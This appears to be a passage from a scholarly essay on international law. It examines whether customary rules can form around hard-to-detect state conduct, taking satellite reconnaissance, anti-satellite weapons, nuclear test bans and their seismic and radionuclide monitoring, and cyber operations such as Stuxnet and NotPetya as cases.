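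The agreements protected only technical means used "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". The clause implied that international law allowed some monitoring by such means, but did not specify what it allowed. The agreements did not list the means or mention satellites, so the two governments could give legal protection to satellites whose existence they still would not confirm.

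The secrecy around reconnaissance satellites was awkward in Washington, where the administration had to persuade Congress that it could catch Soviet cheating. In *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, Richelson (2007) published the internal argument. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to acknowledge the satellites, noting that they were widely known. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, decided against it in June 1972. Two years later the director of central intelligence, William Colby, complained that officials facing questions about verification had to either break security rules or seem evasive.

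Official acknowledgement came in stages:

| Year | What the United States acknowledged |
|---|---|
| 1978 | That it operated photographic reconnaissance satellites |
| 1987 | That some could deliver pictures in nearly real time |
| 1992 | That the NRO existed |
| 1995 | Corona, whose photographs it began to release |
| 1996 | That it also collected signals intelligence from space |

President Carter made the first of these announcements on 1 October 1978, when a new arms agreement again required public confidence in verification. An internal NRO memo, *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978), reminded staff that the agency itself was still "not officially admissible". The State Department later found that the harmful reactions some officials had feared had not occurred.

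Under Aronsson-Storrier's test, conduct counts as state practice only once the acting state acknowledges it. American photography from orbit could not have counted until 1978, when the United States acknowledged it. That seems too late, since Moscow had stopped objecting in 1963 and had agreed in 1972 not to interfere with the satellites. States had worked around the lack of acknowledgement by discussing observation from orbit in general terms. Her test works better for a single secret strike, where other governments may not know who acted or why.

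### Acquiescence, shared interest or treaty

A sceptic who follows Goldsmith and Posner would explain all this without customary law. Both superpowers wanted to observe each other, and the Soviet Union stopped objecting once it had reconnaissance satellites of its own. This coincidence of interest probably explains the Soviet change of position better than any legal argument does. Neither side attacked the other's satellites, perhaps because an attack would have been easy to detect and the victim could have retaliated.

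Self-interest of this kind does not explain the conduct of roughly a hundred other states that had no satellites of their own while foreign satellites crossed over and photographed them. These states could not have shot a satellite down, but they could have protested. In 1976 eight equatorial states claimed rights over the parts of the geostationary orbit above them. A satellite in that orbit stays over one point on the equator. The claim failed, but it shows that states without rockets did contest what happened overhead. Their general silence about satellites in lower orbits is therefore better read as acceptance than as an inability to object.

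*The exclusive making of space law* questions the common view that early space law was unusually inclusive and egalitarian. The superpowers led the negotiations, and some smaller governments may have kept quiet because they thought the outcome was already settled.

The treaty is now the simplest legal basis for free passage, but it came a decade after Sputnik. It also makes later custom harder to prove, since a party that tolerates foreign satellites may only be complying with the treaty. It does not mention reconnaissance, so it cannot by itself explain why states accept spying from orbit. The two 1972 agreements bound only their parties and have since ended, although later arms control treaties repeated the protection for national technical means.

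Freedom of passage probably became custom because states practiced it visibly and others acquiesced, and the treaty then codified it. Acceptance of observation seems to have developed differently. It began with the shared interest of two powers and became law as other states, knowing roughly what the satellites were for, stopped contesting it. Both rules could form without other states seeing the cameras. The cameras' secrecy would have been a far greater obstacle if states had disputed what a satellite could photograph, or how sharply.

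### Anti-satellite weapons

States have made less progress on restricting weapons that attack satellites, and most of it concerns the weapons that are easiest to see. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2021, US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. That December the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to refrain from them.

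The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* (2026) reports that about three dozen countries have made the pledge themselves and that the United States has not run such a test since 2008. But most of these pledges are political promises that a later government can drop. In July 2026 the United States told a UN working group that it preferred voluntary rules for space, and its seven proposals did not include the test pledge.

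No customary ban on destructive anti-satellite tests has formed, because many states have promised restraint without saying that the law requires it, and Russia and China voted against the resolution. Both have tested anti-satellite weapons and are specially affected, so their opposition carries particular weight. There is still a good case for a binding ban. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that it would favour every state seeking to operate in space. Other governments could also detect a breach from the debris.

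Weapons already in orbit are harder to regulate. The Outer Space Treaty prohibits placing nuclear weapons there but not other kinds, and PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons* (2026) reports that experts want it updated. Other states can often track a satellite without learning what it can do. A spacecraft that can approach another to repair it may also be able to disable it. In May 2024 the US representative told the UN Security Council that Russia had just launched what was "likely a counterspace weapon" into the same orbit as an American satellite, according to Global Issues' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council* (2024). The claim rested on an American intelligence assessment that most governments could not check.

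On 14 September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink gave no further detail, including whether the weapons work by physical impact, by jamming signals or by attacking computer systems. China warned of an arms race, and Russia said there was still time to stop one, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reports that in December senior US defence officials acknowledged a new phase of military rivalry in orbit.

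Meink's announcement acknowledged a previously suspected practice, so other governments can now respond to the general claim that a state may station such weapons in space. But they cannot judge whether a particular weapon threatens their satellites. In November a Russian-led alliance repeated its promise not to be the first to place weapons in space and expressly called it a political commitment, according to *集安组织成员国坚守承诺 不首先在太空部署武器* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

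In *Governing Outer Space*, Sandler (2025) concludes that neither treaties nor custom can now produce new binding rules for space. This is persuasive for orbital weapons, because the major powers disagree and cannot easily verify one another's claims. In the 1960s, each superpower could let the other keep its cameras secret because it could tolerate being photographed. A government that suspects a nearby satellite is a weapon has much more reason to ask what is inside.

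## Nuclear testing

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested one. Lawyers still disagree about whether customary international law forbids such tests. The answer depends partly on the kind of test, because some explosions can be detected around the world and others leave almost no trace outside the tunnel where they take place.

Nuclear tests differ in yield, the energy they release. Engineers express yield as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15,000 tonnes.

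| Kind of test | What other states can detect | Last one that a government acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere | A flash, a pressure wave and fallout, often thousands of kilometres away | China, 1980 |
| Underground, above roughly 500 tonnes | Seismic waves, and sometimes radioactive gas | North Korea, 2017 |
| Underground, with a very low yield | Often nothing that distinguishes it from a conventional blast | India and Pakistan, 1998 |

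### The 1963 treaty

The first ban covered the tests that were easiest to detect. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a short history by a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, traces the ban to protests about the effects of testing on health and the environment. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had also discussed banning underground tests, but seismologists could not yet reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies.

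The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not resolve the problem. It prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory. It has no provision for inspections, because each party could watch for breaches with its own instruments. The three powers then tested underground for decades. This is roughly what the detection model predicts, though public anger about fallout also gave governments a reason to stop the visible tests first.

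Detecting a possible nuclear explosion does not always show who caused it. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. No government admitted to a test, and American experts disagreed about whether there had been one. Such an event cannot count for or against a customary rule, because nobody knows whose conduct it was.

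### The *Nuclear Tests* cases

France never joined the 1963 treaty and kept testing nuclear weapons above its Pacific atolls. In May 1973 Australia sued France at the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand brought a parallel case. Because no treaty on testing bound both France and Australia, Australia had to rely on custom. The court provisionally told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and continued testing.

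In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that France would finish its atmospheric tests that year and then test underground. The court held that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if no other state replies. Because France had done so, the judges found by nine votes to six that Australia's claim "no longer had any object", as a summary of *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v France)* puts it. They did not decide whether custom prohibited the tests. In a joint opinion attached to ICJ (1974), four dissenting judges objected to the majority's premise that Australia wanted only to stop the tests, since Australia had also asked for a ruling on the law.

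Judge Petrén, who voted with the majority, did address custom and concluded that no customary ban existed (*Separate Opinion of Judge Petrén*, 1974). The states that had tested in the atmosphere evidently thought it lawful. The parties to the 1963 treaty had reserved a right to withdraw, which suggested to Petrén that they did not think custom already bound them. China had just exploded a powerful bomb in the atmosphere. Most of the countries that received fallout had not protested that the tests broke customary law, and General Assembly resolutions could not replace such protests.

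The argument about withdrawal is weak, because states can leave a treaty and remain bound by the same rule in custom. The 1949 Geneva Conventions also allow withdrawal, and most of their content is now custom. But Petrén was right to focus on whether states able to build nuclear weapons were refraining from atmospheric tests because they thought the law required it. He found no evidence that they were. Judge Gros added that Australia had approved of earlier British and American tests and so could not hold France to a different standard.

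The distinction between atmospheric and underground tests mattered again in 1995, when France resumed underground testing at its atolls. New Zealand tried to reopen its case, and the court refused because its 1974 judgment had concerned atmospheric tests only.

The case for a customary ban on atmospheric tests is much stronger now than in 1974. France stopped testing in the atmosphere that year and China in 1980, although neither had joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty. No state has acknowledged an atmospheric test since, and any state that carried one out could expect other states to detect it.

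### A treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", wherever it takes place. India blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has 187 signatories, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in September 2026 that a 179th state had recently ratified it.

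The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it enters into force. The Arms Control Association (2025), which campaigns for the test ban, argues that an American test explosion would violate this duty. A state that has signed but not ratified can end the duty by making clear that it will not join. The United States has not formally done this. For states that have ratified, the duty lasts only as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed", so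 after thirty years one of them could argue that the duty has lapsed.

The nuclear powers have relied on moratoria, meaning declared suspensions of testing. The Soviet Union announced one in 1990 and the United States in 1992. France and China declared theirs after their last tests in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, met worldwide condemnation and promptly declared moratoria. North Korea has tested six times, from 2006 to 2017.

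### How the monitoring works

The treaty's monitoring system operates even though the treaty does not. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs it and sends the data to member states. According to KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre, 307 of the planned 337 facilities have certification. The full plan is:

| Technology | Planned facilities | What the instruments pick up |
|---|---|---|
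| Seismic | 170 stations | Waves travelling through rock |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound in the oceans, which travels so far that a few stations are enough |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

Seismic stations are the main means of detecting underground tests. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively more of the waves that shake the ground sideways. Analysts compare the two types of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes, and use the waves' arrival times at several stations to locate the event.

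Seismic waves cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large conventional blast produces similar waves. That proof has to come from the radionuclide stations, which test especially for radioactive xenon. Fission produces this gas, and it can seep through cracks because it hardly reacts with rock. The xenon may escape weeks after the explosion or not at all.

*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) put the monitoring system's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. The system detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, including the first and smallest in 2006, when the network was much less complete. Radioactive xenon was less reliable evidence. Stations detected it after the 2006 test and about eight weeks after the 2013 test, but not after the 2009 test.

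North Korea's record shows that the network can detect a fairly small explosion in a closed country. But North Korea also announced its tests, so its record does not show how the network would perform against a state trying to hide one. The network can also help refute false accusations. In April 2026, Rudaw reported, Floyd rejected persistent social media claims that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 had been secret tests.

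Shared data matter as much to the formation of custom as sensitive instruments do, because a government that relies on the monitoring network can protest a test without exposing a spy, and other governments can check the data before taking a side.

### Small and muffled explosions

Below the threshold, detection depends on where the explosion takes place and how close the nearest stations are. A sensitive station may register a very small event without recording enough data to identify it. Mining blasts and minor earthquakes produce many such signals.

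A state can also weaken the seismic signal by decoupling, or exploding the device in a large underground cavity. In a tightly packed hole, the explosion crushes the surrounding rock and sends strong seismic waves through the ground. In a cavity, the gas has room to expand, so it presses more gently on the walls. In 1966 the United States exploded a device of about 380 tonnes in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the cavity reduced the signal by a factor of about seventy. At that rate, a 700-tonne test would produce about the same signal as a 10-tonne test without a cavity.

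Few test sites could match that result. The tester must dig a large cavity unnoticed, keep the radioactive gas inside and judge the yield correctly in advance. Salt is also better suited to decoupling than hard rock. Decoupling can therefore hide some forbidden tests, but it does little for a state that wants to test a large bomb.

Governments are trying to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA, the US agency that maintains nuclear warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada for this purpose (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear test.

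### What "zero yield" forbids

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion but does not define one, which makes the ban hard to apply to experiments that combine conventional explosives with a small amount of plutonium or uranium. If each splitting atom causes, on average, fewer than one other atom to split, the chain reaction dies out and the experiment is subcritical. If each causes more than one, the reaction grows and the experiment is supercritical, even if scientists design it to stop after releasing very little energy.

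The United States, Britain and France say that their moratoria prohibit any supercritical test. This standard is called "zero-yield", which is slightly misleading because even a subcritical experiment releases some nuclear energy. By April 2024 the United States had openly carried out 34 subcritical experiments. Other governments may think that some very small supercritical tests are not "explosions" and so fall outside their commitments.

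This reading has an older precedent. From 1958 to 1961, while the superpowers observed an earlier moratorium, American scientists secretly conducted dozens of tiny supercritical experiments at Los Alamos. The Eisenhower administration decided that these were not weapon tests.

States also have different reasons to want such experiments. The United States has data from more than a thousand tests and spends about $25 billion a year to maintain its warheads without explosive testing. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, former NNSA head Jill Hruby thinks that low-yield tests would provide more information but that the United States does not need them. A country that has conducted fewer tests could learn more from them. The State Department has warned that such differences in interpretation could give some nuclear powers a lasting advantage, especially if they hid what they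 were doing.

The conventional explosive in such an experiment may produce a larger signal than the nuclear reaction. Distant seismometers cannot then show whether the reaction grew or died out. A rule requiring human review of AI-selected targets raises the same problem. States can declare a rule about such conduct, but their restraint cannot confirm the rule, because other states cannot see whether they are refraining.

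### Is there a customary ban on underground tests?

*India and a Customary Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban* (Green, 2011) makes the fullest case for a general ban. By then, most states had accepted the 1996 test-ban treaty, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested since its adoption. The five recognised nuclear powers had jointly condemned India and Pakistan's 1998 tests. The UN Security Council had criticised both countries and also called on all states not to carry out nuclear explosions. Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, had declared in 1996 that non-testing was already "part and parcel of international law". Green concluded that the evidence on balance supported a customary ban, though some doubts remained.

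The number of states that refrain from nuclear testing is weaker evidence of a customary rule against it than it seems. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. As Green acknowledges, such a country may refrain from testing because the treaty bars it from having a bomb at all, not because it recognizes a separate rule on tests. Ratifying a treaty is similarly weak evidence, since it may show only that a state accepts that treaty.

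That leaves the practice of the few states able to test. Green notes that three of the nine nuclear-armed states had tested since 1996, which is a large share if only armed states are specially affected. But states that receive fallout can also be specially affected, and Pacific islanders have at least as much at stake as weapons designers. Giving all the weight to the armed states would confuse interest with power, which the International Law Commission warned against.

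Critics of a customary ban also point out that the governments that condemned the 1998 tests did not say that India and Pakistan had broken customary law. They argue that the Security Council would not have needed to demand an end to the tests if a rule had already existed. Green answers that states often restate rules they think are weak. For example, they banned cluster munitions by treaty although older rules already prohibited indiscriminate weapons. The demand is therefore compatible with a customary rule but does not prove that one existed.

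The moratoria are the hardest evidence to interpret. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, calls them informal and unilateral but reciprocal. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers reaffirmed them "pending the CTBT's entry into force". This wording suggests a temporary policy until a legal duty exists, not a belief that one already does. Under the *Nuclear Tests* judgment, a moratorium could bind the state that declares it, but only if the state meant to bind itself. Governments that call their restraint a moratorium usually choose the word so that they remain free to resume testing.

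Self-interest could also explain the restraint. A test ban preserves the established nuclear powers' lead, and they have less need to test because they have already done so. As long as that remains true, their behaviour would look the same with or without a rule.

Carlson (2019) called it "disputable" whether the ban on nuclear testing is custom or only a de facto norm, and this still seems right for underground tests. The practice is nearly uniform, but the states capable of testing have rarely said that custom obliges them to refrain. A customary ban on atmospheric tests is much easier to defend. For very low yields, there is no agreement on what a ban would prohibit.

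If a general ban has formed, India has a strong claim to be exempt as a persistent objector. It tested in 1974 and 1998, voted against the treaty in the General Assembly and refused to sign. Its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, said that it would not sign, "not now, not ever". India made these objections in public while the supposed rule was still forming.

### How deterrence blocked a ban on use

The clearest judicial account of how nuclear-armed states can prevent a customary rule from forming is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The General Assembly had asked the court in 1994 whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of such weapons.

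No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and supporters of a ban argued that this restraint reflected a belief that the law forbade using one. Nuclear-armed states replied that they had refrained only because the circumstances that might justify use had not arisen. They and their allies relied on deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. A state that openly prepares to use a weapon in some circumstances is not acting as if the law forbids its use in all circumstances.

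The court found states "profoundly divided" over what the decades of non-use meant. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained. The judges saw a "nascent" opinio juris in favour of a ban, but the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" prevented it from becoming law. By eleven votes to three, they found no comprehensive and universal prohibition of nuclear weapons as such in either custom or treaty.

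Existing law still applied to nuclear weapons. The court held that using them would generally violate the laws of war, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president's casting vote decided it.

A few nuclear powers and the many allies that relied on their protection opposed the rule. Their opposition was broad and important enough to stop the rule from forming, rather than only exempting the nuclear powers as persistent objectors. The same kind of opposition could block a rule on AI in nuclear command.

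Deterrence could have this effect because it was public. A threat deters only those who know about it, so governments announced their doctrines, and other states and the court could take them into account. Secret plans to use the weapons would not have counted as opposition.

A different result would let states without a weapon prohibit it for states that openly rely on it. Still, the result may seem unfair to the majority, especially as a nuclear war would harm countries that never accepted deterrence. The opinion does not rule out a customary ban on testing. The nuclear powers' doctrine conflicts directly with a ban on use, but it conflicts with a ban on testing only if they decide they need to test. A state can keep a credible deterrent without exploding warheads, as these powers have done since the 1990s.

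### Accusations and threats since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He later said that Russia and China were testing underground and not talking about it. The administration has not explained what kind of test it means. Matching the alleged Russian and Chinese tests would suggest very small supercritical experiments, but Global Issues' *Resumption of Nuclear-Explosive Testing* (2025) calls it prudent to assume a return to explosive testing.

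The same day, Floyd said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025) that the monitoring system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion". That claim was too strong, as his own figure of 500 tonnes showed three months later.

A few days after Trump's announcement, the United States cast the only vote against a General Assembly resolution supporting the test ban treaty. President Putin ordered officials to study whether Russia should prepare for tests. He said that Russia had always kept its obligations under the treaty and would respond in kind if another state tested. China urged the United States to honour its treaty obligations and its moratorium.

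The United States gave more detail about its accusations in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for others "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", according to Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing* (2026). He said one test took place on 22 June 2020. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, suggested that China had used decoupling. US officials used data from a station in Kazakhstan to estimate that the explosion had a yield of about 10 tonnes. China denied the accusation.

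JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) compares the CTBTO's two statements about the alleged test. On 6 February, Floyd said that the monitoring system had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February, Floyd (2026) added that the system had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the level at which it can identify a nuclear explosion. The statements are compatible because a station can record a tremor without revealing its cause. They neither confirm nor disprove the American claim.

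An inspection might settle the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The accusation therefore rests largely on an American interpretation of a faint signal, and perhaps on intelligence that other governments cannot examine. In May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) noted that the CTBTO had still not been able to substantiate the accusation.

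None of this has led a state to claim that testing is legal. Russia and China deny the tests and invoke the treaty, so they publicly support the prohibition, whatever they may have done in secret. The United States has accused both of breaking their testing moratoria, as judged by its own zero-yield standard, but not of violating customary law. The exchange is therefore weak evidence for a customary ban, but it is no evidence of a right to test.

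An open American test, by contrast, would force other governments to decide whether to protest or follow, particularly if Washington defended it as lawful. The United States, a specially affected state, would also have rejected the supposed rule in practice. But if a customary ban already exists, the United States would be objecting too late to escape it. Kimball (2026), in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, reports that an internal NNSA planning document from February schedules Trump's directive for completion before the end of 2028.

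International officials are worried about precedent. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption of testing could trigger "reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In November Floyd spoke of a possible domino effect, Sputnik reported. Both warnings fit Verdier and Voeten's theory of precedent. An unproved accusation of testing can have a similar effect if a government treats it as permission to test.

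By early December 2026 no state had announced a nuclear test explosion since North Korea's in 2017. Williams (2026), in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the United States and China had been discussing the alleged tests confidentially on the margins of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. In October it emerged that they were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, write that the United States was pushing for the visits, while a CNN source cited in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) said that China had raised the idea first.

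Visits could in principle reveal chain reactions that seismometers cannot detect. In 2023 Hruby proposed that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, which would show whether a chain reaction had grown. The visits that CNN's source described would be to American national laboratories and similar Chinese facilities. Unless they also include the experiment sites, they will not show whether either country is keeping to zero yield.

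## Cyber operations

Cyber operations use software to enter, disrupt or damage computer systems. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground in other countries whether or not a government admits to it, a cyber operation may leave no trace outside the network it enters, and the network's owner may take months to notice. States hide their part in these operations and seldom discuss them afterwards. In the past decade, however, many have published detailed views on the law that applies, giving lawyers a large body of official opinion.

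### Why the operations are hard to count as practice

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers found in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems with some centrifuges, but Iran brought no claim before an international court. The attackers therefore made no legal claim about the operation, and Iran gave little legal response.

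A state that wants to respond to a cyber operation must first work out who was responsible. Investigators have to trace the computers used, identify the people behind them and show that those people were acting for a state. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers had planted code that resembled the work of North Korean hackers, so a government that retaliated immediately might have punished the wrong country. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russian military intelligence until 2020.

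Many victims say nothing, either to avoid revealing what they have detected or because they do the same thing themselves. In June 2015, after hackers stole the personnel files of millions of American officials, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. He also said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese", which is hard to read as a protest against an unlawful act.

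Governments may also keep their legal thresholds secret. In 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, the nominee to lead US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee that the criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified. He expected other countries to define a use of force differently, but they could not compare their definitions with the classified criteria.

Even a public response may reveal little about the law. In 2022 Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on Albanian government networks. A state may cut relations for any reason, so Albania's decision did not show which rule, if any, it thought Iran had broken. The United States accused Iran of disregarding "norms of responsible peacetime State behavior", a phrase from the UN's non-binding norms.

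### The Tallinn Manuals

Experts began to write down rules before most governments did. After cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, CCDCOE, the cyber defence centre in Tallinn, brought together international lawyers to work out how existing law applied. The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) dealt mainly with cyber warfare, and the second (2017) added peacetime operations. Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, says the project's purpose was to provide the experts' views. Neither NATO nor any government adopted the manuals as its own position.

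The manuals are therefore not state practice, and the experts' agreement on a rule is not opinio juris. The manuals can help a lawyer find and interpret what states have done, as treatises helped Justice Gray in *The Paquete Habana*. But the writers Gray relied on could describe centuries of captures and releases, while the Tallinn experts had few acknowledged operations to work from. They often had to reason from older rules, and the commentary records where they disagreed. For instance, they were divided over whether Stuxnet was serious enough to justify force in self-defence.

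A manual also becomes outdated. Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* quotes a remark that the goal was to state the law "right now", and that "right now" meant June 2012. A government that cites the manual years later relies on an old description of the law, but the citation is new evidence of that government's view.

The Tallinn manuals may contribute to custom mainly by prompting states to take positions on the rules. Ingber (2017), in *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, argues that the Tallinn process drove states to consider the rules and develop them further. A foreign ministry that could previously ignore a question now has a published answer to endorse or reject.

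### Efrony and Shany's eleven cases

In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), the legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined whether states were using the Tallinn rules. For eleven incidents after the first manual appeared, they compared the rules with what the governments involved said and did.

In one case, attackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. The United States asked other governments to help stop the traffic, and in 2016 it announced criminal charges against seven Iranians with ties to the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. It also accused one of them of breaking into the control system of a dam in New York state. The head of the FBI said that naming those responsible would "change behavior". The charges rested on American criminal law, and the officials who announced them spoke of harm to American companies but did not mention a breach of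 international law.

Efrony and Shany found that states treated the legal framework as optional and invoked it only when it suited them. States also acted on legal and non-legal tracks at the same time and varied how strictly they enforced the rules. It was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and some showed little interest in making the law more certain. Efrony and Shany thought a growing need for joint responses might eventually make the rules more attractive, because governments acting together need some common standard.

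The study is good evidence of how governments behave after an incident becomes public, but weaker evidence about the many operations that stay secret. Silence about the law is also ambiguous, because a government may reject a Tallinn rule, or accept it but prefer sanctions to a legal argument. Most governments had not yet published their legal views when the study appeared, so it could not test whether doing so would change how they respond to incidents.

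### Who spoke about NotPetya

NotPetya shows that even a notorious cyber operation can produce little law. In June 2017 attackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to deliver malware that permanently scrambled data. The malware then spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. American officials later put the damage at more than $10 billion.

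Some governments knew more than they said publicly. In January 2018 The Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded in November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was responsible for the attack. The US and British governments did not officially accuse Russia until February 2018, almost eight months after the attack.

| Who spoke | What they said or did | Rule of international law they relied on |
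|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Its security service blamed Russian intelligence within days | None |
| Russia | Denied responsibility | None |
| United Kingdom | Blamed the Russian military and spoke of "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty" | Mentioned sovereignty but did not allege a breach of law |
| United States | Called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", imposed sanctions and in 2020 charged six Russian officers | None; the charges used American law |
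| Australia, Canada and New Zealand | Joined in blaming or condemning Russia | None |
| European Union | In 2020 imposed sanctions on a Russian military intelligence unit | None; its sanctions rules distinguish such measures from holding a state responsible |

The attack was public, and several governments had attributed it to Russia. It therefore met the requirement that other states know about a practice, which most covert conduct fails. But Russia did not claim a right to carry out the attack, and its accusers did not explain which rule it had broken. The White House called the attack "indiscriminate", a term from the laws of war, which prohibit attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it did not argue that those laws applied. The silence of most other states is even weaker evidence, because they had no legal claim to answer and many could not check who was responsible.

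Later statements have often followed the same pattern. In May 2022 the European Union blamed Russia for disabling a satellite communications network an hour before the invasion of Ukraine. It called the invasion "illegal" but the cyberattack "unacceptable" and an example of "irresponsible behaviour", which suggests that it deliberately avoided calling the cyberattack illegal.

Public attribution still has some of the effects that the rational-choice model assigns to detection. It damages the offender's reputation and lets allies coordinate sanctions. But a government can do all of this without saying that the offender broke the law, and any resulting restraint may support a political norm instead of a customary rule.

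### Governments begin to publish their views

In September 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, told a Cyber Command conference that established international law applies in cyberspace. In November 2016 his successor, Brian Egan, described a "relative vacuum of public State practice and opinio juris" in *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace* (Egan 2016), which non-governmental groups such as the Tallinn experts were filling. Egan said that these groups' interpretations might not match the legal views of most states, and that governments left guessing about one another's views might misread an incident and escalate it.

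Egan's remedy was for states to publish their views as fully as possible. He thought they could do so in response to an incident, but that it was often easier when no particular operation was at issue. This advice suits a secretive field because a general statement need not reveal any operation. Just Security's *US Transparency Regarding International Law in Cyberspace* judged the call for openness perhaps more important than the legal positions in the speech. CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2016)* now lists the speech as an American position.

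The UN had been working on the subject for longer. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six groups of governmental experts since 2004, followed by two working groups open to all member states. In 2013 a group of experts from 15 states agreed that existing international law applies to states' cyber activities. In 2015 a 20-member group recognised the right of self-defence and four basic principles of the law of war. A 25-member group failed to agree on a report in 2017, after China, Russia and others resisted explicit references to self-defence and the law of war. The experts reached agreement again in 2021, affirming that the law of war applies "only in situations of armed conflict", according to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*.

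The 2015 group also proposed eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Under them, states should:

- cooperate to keep cyberspace stable and secure
- consider all relevant information before blaming another state
- not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts
- help one another against criminal and terrorist uses
- respect human rights online
- not damage critical infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations
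- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer requests for help when another state's infrastructure is under attack
- protect the security of supply chains
- report software vulnerabilities responsibly
- not attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, or use such teams to attack others

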